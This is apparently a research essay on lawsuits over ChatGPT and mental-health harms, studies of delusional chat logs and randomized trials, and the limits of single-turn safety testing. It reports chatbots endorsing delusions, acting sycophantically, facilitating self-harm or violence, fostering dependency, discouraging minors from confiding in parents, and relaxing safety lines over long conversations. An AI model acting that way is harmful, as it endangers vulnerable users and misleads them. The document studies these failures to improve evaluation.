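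A woman suing over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The claim that OpenAI could not have known depends on what the chats contained and on whether any person or software was reading them as a whole.

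### The states' suits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states coordinated their filings, used the same outside lawyers and included long identical passages. Florida's suit raises similar concerns, so nine state courts may consider many of the same claims in parallel.

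The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful. For example, they allege that it encouraged or failed to discourage suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and reinforced delusions. They argue that its sycophancy and imitation of human emotion were ways to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. They also bring claims about children's data, and Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

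Arizona's lawsuit comes closest to addressing long use. According to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*, the state alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to simulate compassion and encourage prolonged engagement, including by minors, and that the chatbot sometimes discouraged minors from telling parents or friends what they had told it. OpenAI responded that it has safeguards and continues to strengthen them.

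When a state sues over misleading safety claims, its main argument depends on what OpenAI told the public and what the company knew at the time. Unlike a bereaved family suing over a death, the state can make its argument without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular person's death.

### Where the California cases stand

On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that one court handle 12 of the California cases together, including Raine and the seven from November. OpenAI supported the request. The Raines and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another of the suits, opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases until a coordination judge took over. Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the group, which had grown to 33 cases by December.

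The main legal dispute is whether a chatbot is a product. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would shield it from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families reply that choices such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety are design defects. According to Mondaq, the court in Raine had not yet decided as of early 2026 whether OpenAI owed Adam a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused his death. In December KQED still described the families as waiting to learn whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

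In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a separate wrongful-death suit about ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths. He found that the state cases would not resolve all of the suit's claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

### Three theories of fault

The lawsuits blame the companies in three ways, and only one of them is a claim that safety behavior declined.

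| Theory | What went wrong | What complete chat logs should show if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards wore down | Protections that worked early in an exchange weakened as it grew | Safe replies to early warning signs and worse replies to similar ones later, from the same model |
| The product was unsafe from the start | The company released a model with weak rules and too little testing | Bad replies in short conversations and first exchanges as well |
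| The design sought engagement | Flattery, memory and constant availability kept people talking and made them dependent | Rising use and replies that prolong the chat, whether or not safety gets worse |

The amended Raine complaint does plead the first theory. It quotes OpenAI's August 2025 statement about long interactions and accuses the company of hiding the flaw. It also compares GPT-4o's scores on requests for self-harm instructions, which were perfect in single-prompt tests and 73.5% in tests with several turns of conversation. That gap may partly reflect the harder cases in OpenAI's newer tests.

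Yet the Raines don't want their case to rest on this theory. Later in the complaint, Edelson PC calls the degradation story "a distraction" from what it considers the real problem, the removal of the rule that barred ChatGPT from engaging on self-harm. It adds that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning at all, even in a first exchange. This argument has an obvious tactical advantage, because removing a rule sounds like a choice executives made, while safeguards fading in unusual conditions sounds like an engineering failure. But the complaint is also making a factual claim about first exchanges, and if the transcripts support it, conversation length cannot explain those replies.

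The seven November suits emphasize the other two theories. According to the plaintiffs' motion, these suits and Raine's all allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable testing or guardrails, failed to warn users and built in features that foster dependency. The motion does not list safeguards that wear down among the shared allegations, but some of the seven complaints may still include that claim. Garcia reportedly alleged missing protections and dependence. Bernard and Hendrix describe the states' suits as alleging false claims of safety, guardrails that are easy to get around and manipulation to increase engagement.

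The theories are compatible. A product that rewards people for continuing to talk will produce more long conversations, and if safeguards are weaker in those conversations, the design will expose users to the weaker safeguards more often. The Raines make roughly this argument when they say OpenAI built GPT-4o to encourage long exchanges but tested it mostly on isolated prompts.

### What a complaint can prove

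If a transcript is genuine and complete for the exchange it covers, it proves that the chatbot wrote those words to that person. OpenAI objected that the Raine excerpts lacked context, not that they were false. Even one conversation in which a 16-year-old received self-harm instructions would show that several layers of safeguards can fail together.

Transcripts are much weaker evidence about causation. Adam's use rose from under an hour a day to nearly four as his condition worsened, but the rise could have been a cause of his decline, a symptom of it, or both. The Raines quote an estimate by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked about suicide with ChatGPT and still died. The estimate does not show how many of them ChatGPT harmed or how many other people it helped. To measure either effect, researchers would have to compare users with similar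 people who did not use a chatbot, and a complaint about one person contains no such comparison.

The number of suits doesn't measure how often these harms occur. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to the plaintiffs' own motion, and lawyers tend to bring the cases with the most damaging transcripts. But many families may never find out what a relative was discussing. The Raines learned of Adam's conversations only because they searched his devices after he died.

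Court proceedings could produce better evidence than the complaints do. The lawyers in the November suits expected to collect terabytes of records and question at least 20 company employees and 15 experts. If graders had a complete chat history, with dates, moderation scores and the model behind each reply, they could compare ChatGPT's responses to similar warning signs in December and in April. That would test whether the safeguards weakened over time for at least one person. If the parties settle first, as they did in Garcia, those records may never become public.

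## What do records and trials of long-term use show?

Lawyers chose the chat excerpts quoted in the lawsuits. Some researchers have instead studied whole chat histories from people who reported harm, and others have run randomized trials in which volunteers used chatbots for weeks. The histories contain severe failures, while the trials mostly show small average effects.

### Nineteen chat histories

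In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) analyzed 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who said, or whose relatives said, that a chatbot had caused psychological harm. The researchers found participants through a public survey, the Human Line Project (a support community for people harmed by AI) and referrals from journalists. They left out histories that showed no evidence of delusions, so all 19 users showed delusional thinking because of how they were selected, and the study can't be used to estimate how common such cases are.

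The histories of the 11 users whose files included dates span 346 to 1,006 days. One person exchanged 121,415 messages with chatbots over 583 days, or about 208 a day. Those messages make up 31% of the collection. Most of the messages with a known model involved GPT-4o.

Most of the conversations were short, with a median of 14 messages, but a few very long ones raised the mean to 82. Conversations did not steadily get longer over months of use. Of the 14 people who supplied more than one conversation, 12 had their longest in the first half of their history. The longest overall, at 5,067 messages, was among the first few of that user's 323 conversations.

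About half the histories involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved the idea that the AI was sentient. Some began with ordinary requests. One user asked for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Some users developed rituals and coded messages to bring back "their" chatbot in each session, so earlier conversations could still influence a new chat. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

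### What the judge model counted

Moore and colleagues wrote 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as claim to be sentient. They had a judge model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, read each message along with the three before it and score how well it matched each code. By these scores, averaged across users, 15.5% of user messages and 29.4% of chatbot messages endorsed a delusion, 37.5% of chatbot messages attached grand significance to the user or the conversation, and more than 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic in some way.

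The sycophancy figure is less alarming than it sounds, because one of the codes covers restating the user's points to show understanding, as good listeners do. The study also doesn't compare these 19 people with heavy users who came to no harm. If chatbots flatter those users just as often, flattery alone can't explain the harm.

To check the judge, the researchers labeled 560 messages themselves. Its agreement with the human majority had a kappa of 0.566, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The humans agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.613. Most of the judge's errors were false positives. It missed only 8 of the 191 messages that the humans considered a match, but flagged 116 that they did not. For grand significance, the humans confirmed just 4 of the 13 messages it flagged, so the true share may be well below 37.5%. The judge could also make mistakes in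 long chats because it is given only three earlier messages, which may not show that the user and chatbot began writing a story 200 messages ago.

### Romantic messages and longer conversations

After a message in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. This estimate comes from a regression, which the researchers ran separately for each code:

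log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message has the code, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation already over)

Raising *e* to the power β₁ gives the ratio of the remaining length with the code to the remaining length without it. The last term makes the regression compare messages at the same relative position, such as halfway through.

The result doesn't show that romance keeps people talking, because the number of messages left halfway through a conversation depends on its total length. Suppose users flirt only after 200 messages, and flirting has no effect on when they stop. Every romantic message would then come from a conversation of more than 200 messages. A romantic message at the halfway point would have at least 100 messages after it, while the halfway point of a typical 14-message chat has 7. The regression would link romance to longer conversations even though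 the conversations were already long when the flirting began. Loneliness or some other factor could also make someone both more romantic and more talkative.

Moore and colleagues acknowledge in their abstract that these topics could "promote or result from" excessive use. They also suggest that safeguards against romance and claims of sentience may weaken over many turns. In their conclusion, however, they write that relational themes "promoted" extremely long conversations, a causal claim that the regression can't establish.

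### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

The researchers checked by hand every user message the judge had flagged as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. They relied on the judge to classify the chatbots' responses.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal messages | After violent messages |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act | 56.4% | 16.7% |
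| Encouraged or facilitated the act | 9.9% | 33.3% |

A response can count in more than one row. The 9.9% is about seven cases, and even that number is uncertain. In a check of ten messages from the whole collection that the judge had flagged as facilitating self-harm, a majority of human raters agreed with only three of the flags. The result for facilitating violence was the same. Even so, the judge found no discouragement of self-harm or referral to help in the responses to more than 40% of the suicidal messages.

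The preprint's results section gives 17% as the share of cases in which chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence, but its introduction and a chart give a third. The team's project page, which cites the version published at the FAccT conference, gives 33.3% for encouragement and 16.7% for discouragement. The results section probably gives the discouragement figure by mistake.

These percentages describe very few people. Only three users sent five or more of the suicidal messages, and only two sent five or more of the violent ones. The figures also pool messages from every point in a conversation. They show that the chatbots responded inconsistently, but not whether responses at message 300 were worse than at message 3. (The same logs later became the basis of a test for new models, which Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) describe in *DelusionEval*.)

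### How user and chatbot reinforce false beliefs

A chatbot that endorses delusions may be leading the user on or merely echoing ideas the user would have had anyway. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to distinguish these possibilities using 390,447 messages from 19 people in the same project. They built a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, by an amount that fades as the conversation continues. For a user's message, it has the form:

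log-odds of a delusional message = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here α is the user's baseline, z₁ is the sum of the fading effects of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and z₂ is the same sum for the user's own. A matching equation describes the chatbot's messages, so there are four paths of influence.

The researchers then refitted the model without the chatbot's influence on the user. The version with influence in both directions fitted the data significantly better. With about 180,000 user messages, though, even a modest improvement in prediction would be statistically significant, so the size of each influence is more informative. The last column of the table converts the paper's averages from log-odds.

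| Path of influence | Initial strength (β) | Half-life, in messages by whoever is influenced | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.5 | 1.3 times higher |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.8 | 1.5 times higher |
| User on self | 1.01 | 2.4 | 1.5 times higher |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.5 | 3.0 times higher |

A delusional message from the user strongly affects the chatbot's next reply, but the effect soon fades. The chatbot's own earlier messages have the largest influence overall. The effect of endorsing a delusion has a half-life of two or three messages, and repeated endorsements add up if each comes before the previous effect has faded. This fits Anthropic's observation that a model continuing a troubled conversation tends to stay consistent with the replies already in it. If the pattern is causal, testers should check whether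 a chatbot can recover from a bad reply, as well as whether it avoids giving one.

However, the evidence for causation is limited. The method detects whether one thing helps predict another, and a shared topic could produce the same pattern. If a user and a chatbot spend 40 messages on a theory of time travel, each delusional message will predict the next, regardless of who is leading the conversation. The labeling may strengthen this pattern, because the judge saw the three preceding messages when it classified each one, so an earlier delusional message could have influenced the next label. Mehta and colleagues also did not model the effect of refusals and corrections, so their results don't show how well disagreement from a chatbot works.

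### Trials lasting weeks

Randomized trials assign people to chatbots by chance, so the groups should otherwise be similar and a clear difference in outcomes can be attributed to the chatbot. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a trial by MIT and OpenAI that compared text with voice and also compared different conversation topics (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with the user (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) varied how much a chatbot agreed with the user (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*). Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead paid people to stop using AI (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases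 Social Interaction*).

| What the trial varied | Participants | Length | Amount of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text or voice, and topic | 981 adults | 4 weeks | At least 5 minutes a day |
| Relationship-seeking, topic and memory | 2,028 UK adults | 4 weeks | 5 to 10 minutes every weekday |
| Sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none | 1,364 US adults | 3 weeks | 12 conversations |
| Giving up AI assistants for 14 days or 1 day | 625 US users of ChatGPT | 2 weeks, with a follow-up 2 weeks later | At least 15 minutes a day before the trial |

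#### Heavier use and loneliness

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose life got worse in the second week might have felt lonelier and used ChatGPT more as a result.

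The randomized comparisons produced small effects, some favorable. With time spent held constant, people who used a chatbot with a neutral voice were less lonely than those who used text (by 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4) and less emotionally dependent (by 0.07 on a scale from 1 to 5). For a more expressive voice, the differences were 0.03 and 0.11. These advantages shrank or disappeared among heavier users. People assigned personal topics were 0.03 points lonelier but 0.06 points less dependent than those who chose their own topics.

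Loneliness and socializing both fell slightly across all groups over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues gave every group a chatbot, so they couldn't rule out other causes such as holidays or the season.

#### Attachment without lasting benefit

Kirk and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, to make five versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm and personal. In the first session, participants rated the versions that sought a relationship 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than those that avoided one. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points.

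Attachment didn't fade in the same way. Averaged over the month, users of the relationship-seeking versions reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended. That sadness grew each week in every group, but it grew faster among these users. Their wish for AI companionship was also nearly 6 points stronger at the end of the month. Moderately warm versions had the strongest effect, and the researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was not much less warm than those.

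The relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood slightly more right after a chat, but this benefit shrank over the month. They had no detectable effect on emotional health (an estimated difference of 0.00 standard deviations) or social health. The topic mattered slightly more, as people assigned to emotional conversations had emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse after a month than those assigned to politics. A comparison with 1,506 people who had only a single chat suggests that talking about politics helped, not that talking about feelings did harm, but people were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

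Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of the trial's participants as showing signs of dependency, because over the month those participants wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimated one additional such person for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also emotional. But the trial measured wanting as sadness that conversations were ending, which rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. That is weaker evidence of dependency than continued use despite harm, which is what people usually mean by addiction.

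A smaller trial, summarized in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. It found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had been more habit-forming than the chats.

#### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be sycophantic, neutral or challenging. Participants discussed personal dilemmas with it, mostly about whether to do something unwise, such as neglect sleep. After three weeks, those with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their real-world social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral version. The difference is small (*d* = 0.20). A randomly chosen user of the sycophantic version would be less satisfied than a randomly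 chosen user of the neutral one about 56% of the time.

The sycophantic group was also nearly as willing to seek advice from the chatbot as from friends and family. The gap in willingness was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a 7-point scale (*d* = 0.19). This was the only one of the trial's four main outcomes to show a clear effect. The sycophantic chatbot did not significantly change the other three, which were how well people felt others understood them, how intellectually humble they were and how favorably they rated themselves. It also did not reduce the time they spent with other people, and their well-being was no worse than with the other chatbots.

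Most of the change in willingness to seek advice appeared early in the three weeks and then persisted. But participants felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, even though the researchers reset its history after every conversation. A sense of connection can therefore grow without a long context or a memory feature.

Trends like these are easy to overinterpret. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared groups using sycophantic, balanced or challenging chatbots over three weeks. The sycophantic group increasingly treated its chatbot as an oracle on personal questions, and it was the only group with a statistically significant increase. But the trends in the three groups did not differ significantly from one another (p = 0.99), so the study doesn't show that sycophancy caused the increase.

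#### What happens when people stop

Zhao and colleagues studied people who already used ChatGPT, mostly for practical tasks. Those who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than those who gave them up for one day. They also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Their emotional state, general well-being and time spent working did not change significantly. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, although only 442 of the 625 participants answered that survey.

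The effect was larger among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but it did not depend on how long they used ChatGPT each day. This is one of the few trial results that bear on long-term use. However, account age was not randomly assigned, and early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways. Participants also knew whether they had given up AI, so some may have made a special effort to see friends or expected to feel better.

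### Why the two kinds of evidence are hard to combine

The chat histories and the trials cover very different people and amounts of use, so they don't contradict each other. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the month. Adam Raine's parents say he spent more time than that with ChatGPT on an average day in March 2025. The trial participants exchanged about 11 messages a day, compared with 208 for the heaviest user in the chat histories.

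Trials of this size also can't measure rare harms. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At that rate, a sample of 2,028 people would include one or two. If one version of a chatbot doubled the rate, the groups would differ by about one person, which researchers could not distinguish from chance.

A small average can also hide a large effect on a few people. A drop of 0.19 points in social satisfaction could mean that everyone became slightly less satisfied, or that one person in ten dropped by 1.9 points and nobody else changed. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for a larger effect among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice and did not find one, but these traits did not include a history of psychosis or suicidal thoughts.

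Like the lawsuits, the chat histories include severe cases but no comparison group, so they can't show how many of the 19 would have developed delusions anyway. They also can't show how many people a chatbot helped, because the researchers were looking for harm. Moore and colleagues cite a trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used a chatbot built for therapy improved more than those on a waiting list.

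Longer trials would narrow the gap, but only up to a point. Mehta and colleagues note that giving people a chatbot to see whether it makes them delusional would be unethical. Researchers can more easily justify taking a chatbot away, as Zhao and colleagues did, or comparing the usual version with one designed to be safer. Either kind of trial could include people who already use chatbots for hours a day, whom the existing trials have mostly missed.

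## Why do tests with short prompts miss these failures?

Chat histories and month-long trials come from models that people already use. Developers also need tests they can run before deciding whether to release a new model. The simplest kind sends the model one message and grades the reply.

### What a single-turn score measures

In a single-turn test, the tester writes a large set of prompts, sends each one in a new conversation and has a judge model mark each reply as acceptable or not. Anthropic's suicide and self-harm test includes clearly dangerous requests, harmless questions about subjects such as suicide prevention research, and ambiguous messages that might be fiction or an indirect sign of distress. Without the harmless questions, a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of the harmless questions.

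The score also depends on what counts as a pass. Under OpenAI's "not_unsafe" measure, a reply passes if it contains nothing the company's policies prohibit, even if it is cold or useless.

A single-turn score estimates how often a model fails on a first message similar to those in the test. If the failure rate is 0.2%, 1,000 test prompts will produce about two bad replies. Most developers would be pleased with that result, but it covers only first messages, and someone in a long crisis sends many more.

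### The risk over 300 replies

Suppose each reply to a sensitive message has a probability *p* of being bad. If the replies fail independently, the chance of at least one bad reply among *n* is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance of a bad reply in each exchange (*p*) is 0.2%, about 45% of people who have 300 such exchanges (*n*) with the model will get at least one bad reply, even though the model never gets worse.

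Suppose one model fails on 0.2% of replies throughout a 300-reply conversation, while another model's failure rate climbs steadily from 0.2% at the first reply to 1% at the 300th. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is about 45% for the first model and 84% for the second. A single-turn test would give both models the same score because it measures only the first reply.

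Both calculations assume that one bad reply doesn't change the chance of the next, which is probably wrong. Mehta and colleagues found that a chatbot's own delusional messages were the strongest predictor of more of them, which suggests that failures cluster. The table shows how much clustering affects the results.

| How failures occur over 300 replies | Chance of at least one bad reply | Average number of bad replies for people who get any |
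|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.2%, independent | 45% | 1.3 |
| Rising from 0.2% to 1%, independent | 84% | 2.2 |
| 0.2% on average, in runs of ten | 6% | 10 |
| 0.2% of people get only bad replies, everyone else gets none | 0.2% | 300 |

The first, third and fourth rows all have 600 bad replies per 1,000 people. When the bad replies are clustered, fewer people get one, but each of them gets more, and a run of ten replies encouraging a delusion may do much more harm than ten lapses spread among ten people. A failure rate from a single-turn test can't distinguish between these cases.

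Small tests also measure low failure rates imprecisely. Two failures in 1,000 prompts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.7%. Over 300 independent replies, the chance of at least one bad reply would then be between 7% and 89%. Even a test with no failures in 1,000 prompts can't rule out a failure rate of 0.3%, which would make that chance 59%.

### What a list of prompts leaves out

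The people most at risk send a tiny share of all messages. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. A tester sampling at random would need about 10 million messages to find 1,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Testers therefore write prompts or pick out difficult cases, so their tests cover only the dangers they thought of. OpenAI had long tested new models on suicide and self-harm, but it didn't add emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard tests until October 2025.

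Test writers also can't easily invent the histories that precede the worst replies. In the 19 chat histories that Moore and colleagues analyzed, the judge model labeled 21.2% of the chatbot's messages as misrepresenting itself as sentient. When one of those users mentioned suicide, the context might have included hundreds of messages in which the chatbot claimed to be conscious or played a romantic partner. Few testers would think to write such a history, and a single-turn test would include only the last message.

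Some replies are harmful only as a pattern. Suppose a man complains that his sister forgot his birthday, and a chatbot agrees that this was thoughtless. Most graders would pass that reply. If the chatbot takes his side in 60 such complaints about everyone he knows, it may help cut him off from them, but a grader who sees the replies one at a time would pass all 60.

A pattern can also develop within a few messages. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues asked 43 therapists and trainees to play fictional clients talking to OLMo-2-32b, an open model. Each client sent seven messages, and each message disclosed a new risk factor for suicide, such as hopelessness or a previous attempt. The therapists graded 829 replies. As the disclosures added up, the model became less likely to invite the client to keep talking.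 This goes against good clinical practice because the person may feel dismissed. A grader who saw only one of these replies could notice that it lacked an invitation, but not that invitations were becoming less likely as the conversation went on.

The study tested only one model and five of the 5,040 possible orders of the risk factors. The number of messages and the number of risk factors also rose together, so Judd and colleagues could not tell whether the model was responding to a longer conversation or a more worrying one.

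Another obstacle is that developers replace models faster than some harms develop. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, ten weeks after the company released Fable 5.1 and 22 weeks after it released Fable 5. A study that followed new users of Fable 5 for seven months, about the period the Raine complaint covers, would end in January 2027, after Anthropic had released two successors. Such schedules make it impractical to study how people change over months before each release, but developers can still test long conversations, since a simulated user can send 300 messages in a single session.

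### Testing the model or testing the product

Another weakness of most published tests, including those with many turns, is that researchers send prompts through the API, the programming interface for software developers, while the public uses a website or app with its own system prompt and filters. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) checked whether the two give the same results.

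Researchers ran 56 conversations, using the same 14 opening messages for each of four combinations of model and interface. The openings involved conspiracy theories, signs of mania or psychosis, and speculative ideas. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who could be led into delusional thinking. Each conversation had 20 user messages and 20 replies. To test the ChatGPT website, research assistants copied every message across by hand.

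Two assistants graded each reply for four harmful behaviors (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four protective ones (pushback, de-escalation, redirection and referral to help). They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, and a reply could contain several instances. The table shows the average total per reply.

| Model and interface | Harmful behavior | Protective behavior | Referral to help alone |
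|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o, website | 7.40 | 2.39 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 | 1.50 |
| GPT-5, website | 2.26 | 3.22 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than on the website. GPT-5 behaved better through the API, though with only 14 conversations in each condition that difference could be due to chance. If it is real, nobody can correct published API scores by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, because the API may make one model look worse than it is on the website and another look better.

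OpenAI describes both API versions as matching the models in ChatGPT, so the cause may lie in the software around the model. Kirgis and colleagues mention system prompts, safety filters and a router that moves sensitive conversations to a different model. They ran the website tests in ChatGPT's temporary chats to keep earlier conversations from affecting later ones, so even those tests left out memory.

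A test that stopped after one reply would have favored GPT-4o, although on the website it and GPT-5 referred the user to help about equally often overall. GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's started low and increased until near the end. The two models also reinforced delusions to a similar degree in the first few turns and diverged sharply only in the second half. One research assistant noted that GPT-4o recommended professional help early in a conversation, then escalated rapidly after about the seventh turn.

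Scores can also go out of date quickly. The opening messages came from Spiral-Bench, a public test whose creator had run GPT-5 through the same API endpoint in mid-August 2025 and found that harmful behavior outweighed protective behavior about ten to one. By early October, protective behavior outweighed harmful behavior. OpenAI's 3 October update to the model may explain the reversal, but the company did not publish its account of the changes until 27 October. Until then, anyone relying on the August score would have misjudged the updated model, which was still called GPT-5.

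These results are rough. The two human graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41, although the main comparisons held whichever grader the researchers used. A simulated user may not behave like a person in distress, and 40 messages is less than a hundredth the length of the longest conversation in the logs Moore and colleagues studied.

### What developers test before release

By autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both testing new models with more than single prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published with the model in September, describes its multi-turn tests. Policy experts write a description of a user's personality, goals and tactics, and an older Claude model plays that user. A conversation counts as appropriate only if the tested model behaves well throughout. The table shows the results for suicide and self-harm, first without a system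 prompt and then with the one used on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site.

| Model | Single-turn, no system prompt | Multi-turn, no system prompt | Single-turn, claude.ai prompt | Multi-turn, claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 99.30% | 60% (± 14) | 100% | 94% (± 7) |
| Opus 5 | 99.28% | 69% (± 9) | 100% | 90% (± 9) |
| Sonnet 5 | 98.80% | 63% (± 10) | 99.82% | 90% (± 6) |
| Fable 5 | 99.34% | 58% (± 14) | 99.91% | 100% |

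The drop from 99.30% to 60% is partly due to a change in what is measured, since the first figure is a share of replies and the second is a share of whole conversations. If a model had an independent 0.7% chance of failing at each reply, about 40% of 73-reply conversations would include a failure. Anthropic's description of the test does not give the number of turns. If each conversation had ten replies, the failure rate would have to be about 5% per reply, seven times the single-turn rate. The multi-turn test is also stricter. For example, Anthropic's reviewers objected when the model acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, even in replies that discouraged self-harm.

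The claude.ai system prompt raises Fable 5.1's multi-turn score by 34 points, but Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude may lose track of its instructions over long conversations. Without knowing how long the test conversations were, outsiders can't tell whether the 94% score would hold at message 300. Companies that build their own chatbots on the API don't get this prompt, though Anthropic encourages them to write something similar. The scores also leave out other protections in the finished product, such as real-time monitoring.

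Scores are also hard to compare over time. Opus 4.5 scored 86% in Anthropic's multi-turn scenarios in December 2025, well above any of these newer models without a system prompt. The gap may be due to changes in the test, which Anthropic updates between releases. But Anthropic did report some regressions on suicide and self-harm when it introduced Fable 5 in June 2026, and said changes to the system prompt had largely dealt with them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the one for Fable 5.1, describes Opus 5.5's mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5.

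Anthropic also reported a weakness that closely resembles decline within a conversation. Its reviewers found that Fable 5.1 "sometimes relaxed a line it had already drawn", and the company said the model had room to improve at keeping to a safety judgment over a long conversation. The pattern was not widespread, and the reviewers were discussing harmful requests in general, not only conversations with people in distress. The card's mental health section covers suicide, self-harm and disordered eating but not delusions, and it reports multi-turn findings on disordered eating only as written observations.

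OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test using conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intention, but the whole conversation can. OpenAI ran the test with and without "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, and reported significant gains for GPT-6 Astra on all the sets. The description of the test does not state how long the conversations are. OpenAI built its main set of difficult prompts from real use because models had begun to score near the top on its older tests.

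OpenAI already measures cumulative risk in another part of the same card. When it tests whether attackers can get past the model's safeguards, it allows them a fixed number of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The same scoring would suit conversations with people in distress, with sensitive messages in place of attacks. A developer could then report the share of simulated users who received no bad replies across 300 sensitive messages.

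### What short tests do well

Short tests are still worth running because they detect small changes that a multi-turn test of ordinary size would miss. Anthropic's broadest single-turn test covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 94.67% of the harmful requests, compared with 96.34% for Opus 5. Anthropic traced most of the difference to questions about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. A test with a margin of error of 14 percentage points could not have detected a difference that small.

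Single prompts are also easier to repeat. The tester can send the same text to every model, so a change in the score comes from the model, chance or the grading. A simulated user responds to whatever the model writes, so two models soon face different conversations. Some failures also occur on the first message, which makes a model unsafe at any conversation length. In the suicide and self-harm test without a system prompt, 0.7% of Fable 5.1's replies failed.

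Tests with short prompts are also much cheaper. Because the model rereads the history before each reply, the text it processes grows with roughly the square of the conversation's length. If every message is 100 tokens long, the model reads a total of 9 million tokens in a conversation with 300 replies. At the prices Anthropic announced for Fable 5.2 ($8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written), 1,000 single prompts would cost about $5. A thousand conversations of 300 replies would cost about $73,000, before any discount for repeated text and without counting hidden reasoning, the simulated user or the grading. Few university researchers could pay that for every new model, but it is a small expense for a company that sells access to one.

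## What happens in simulated conversations as they grow longer?

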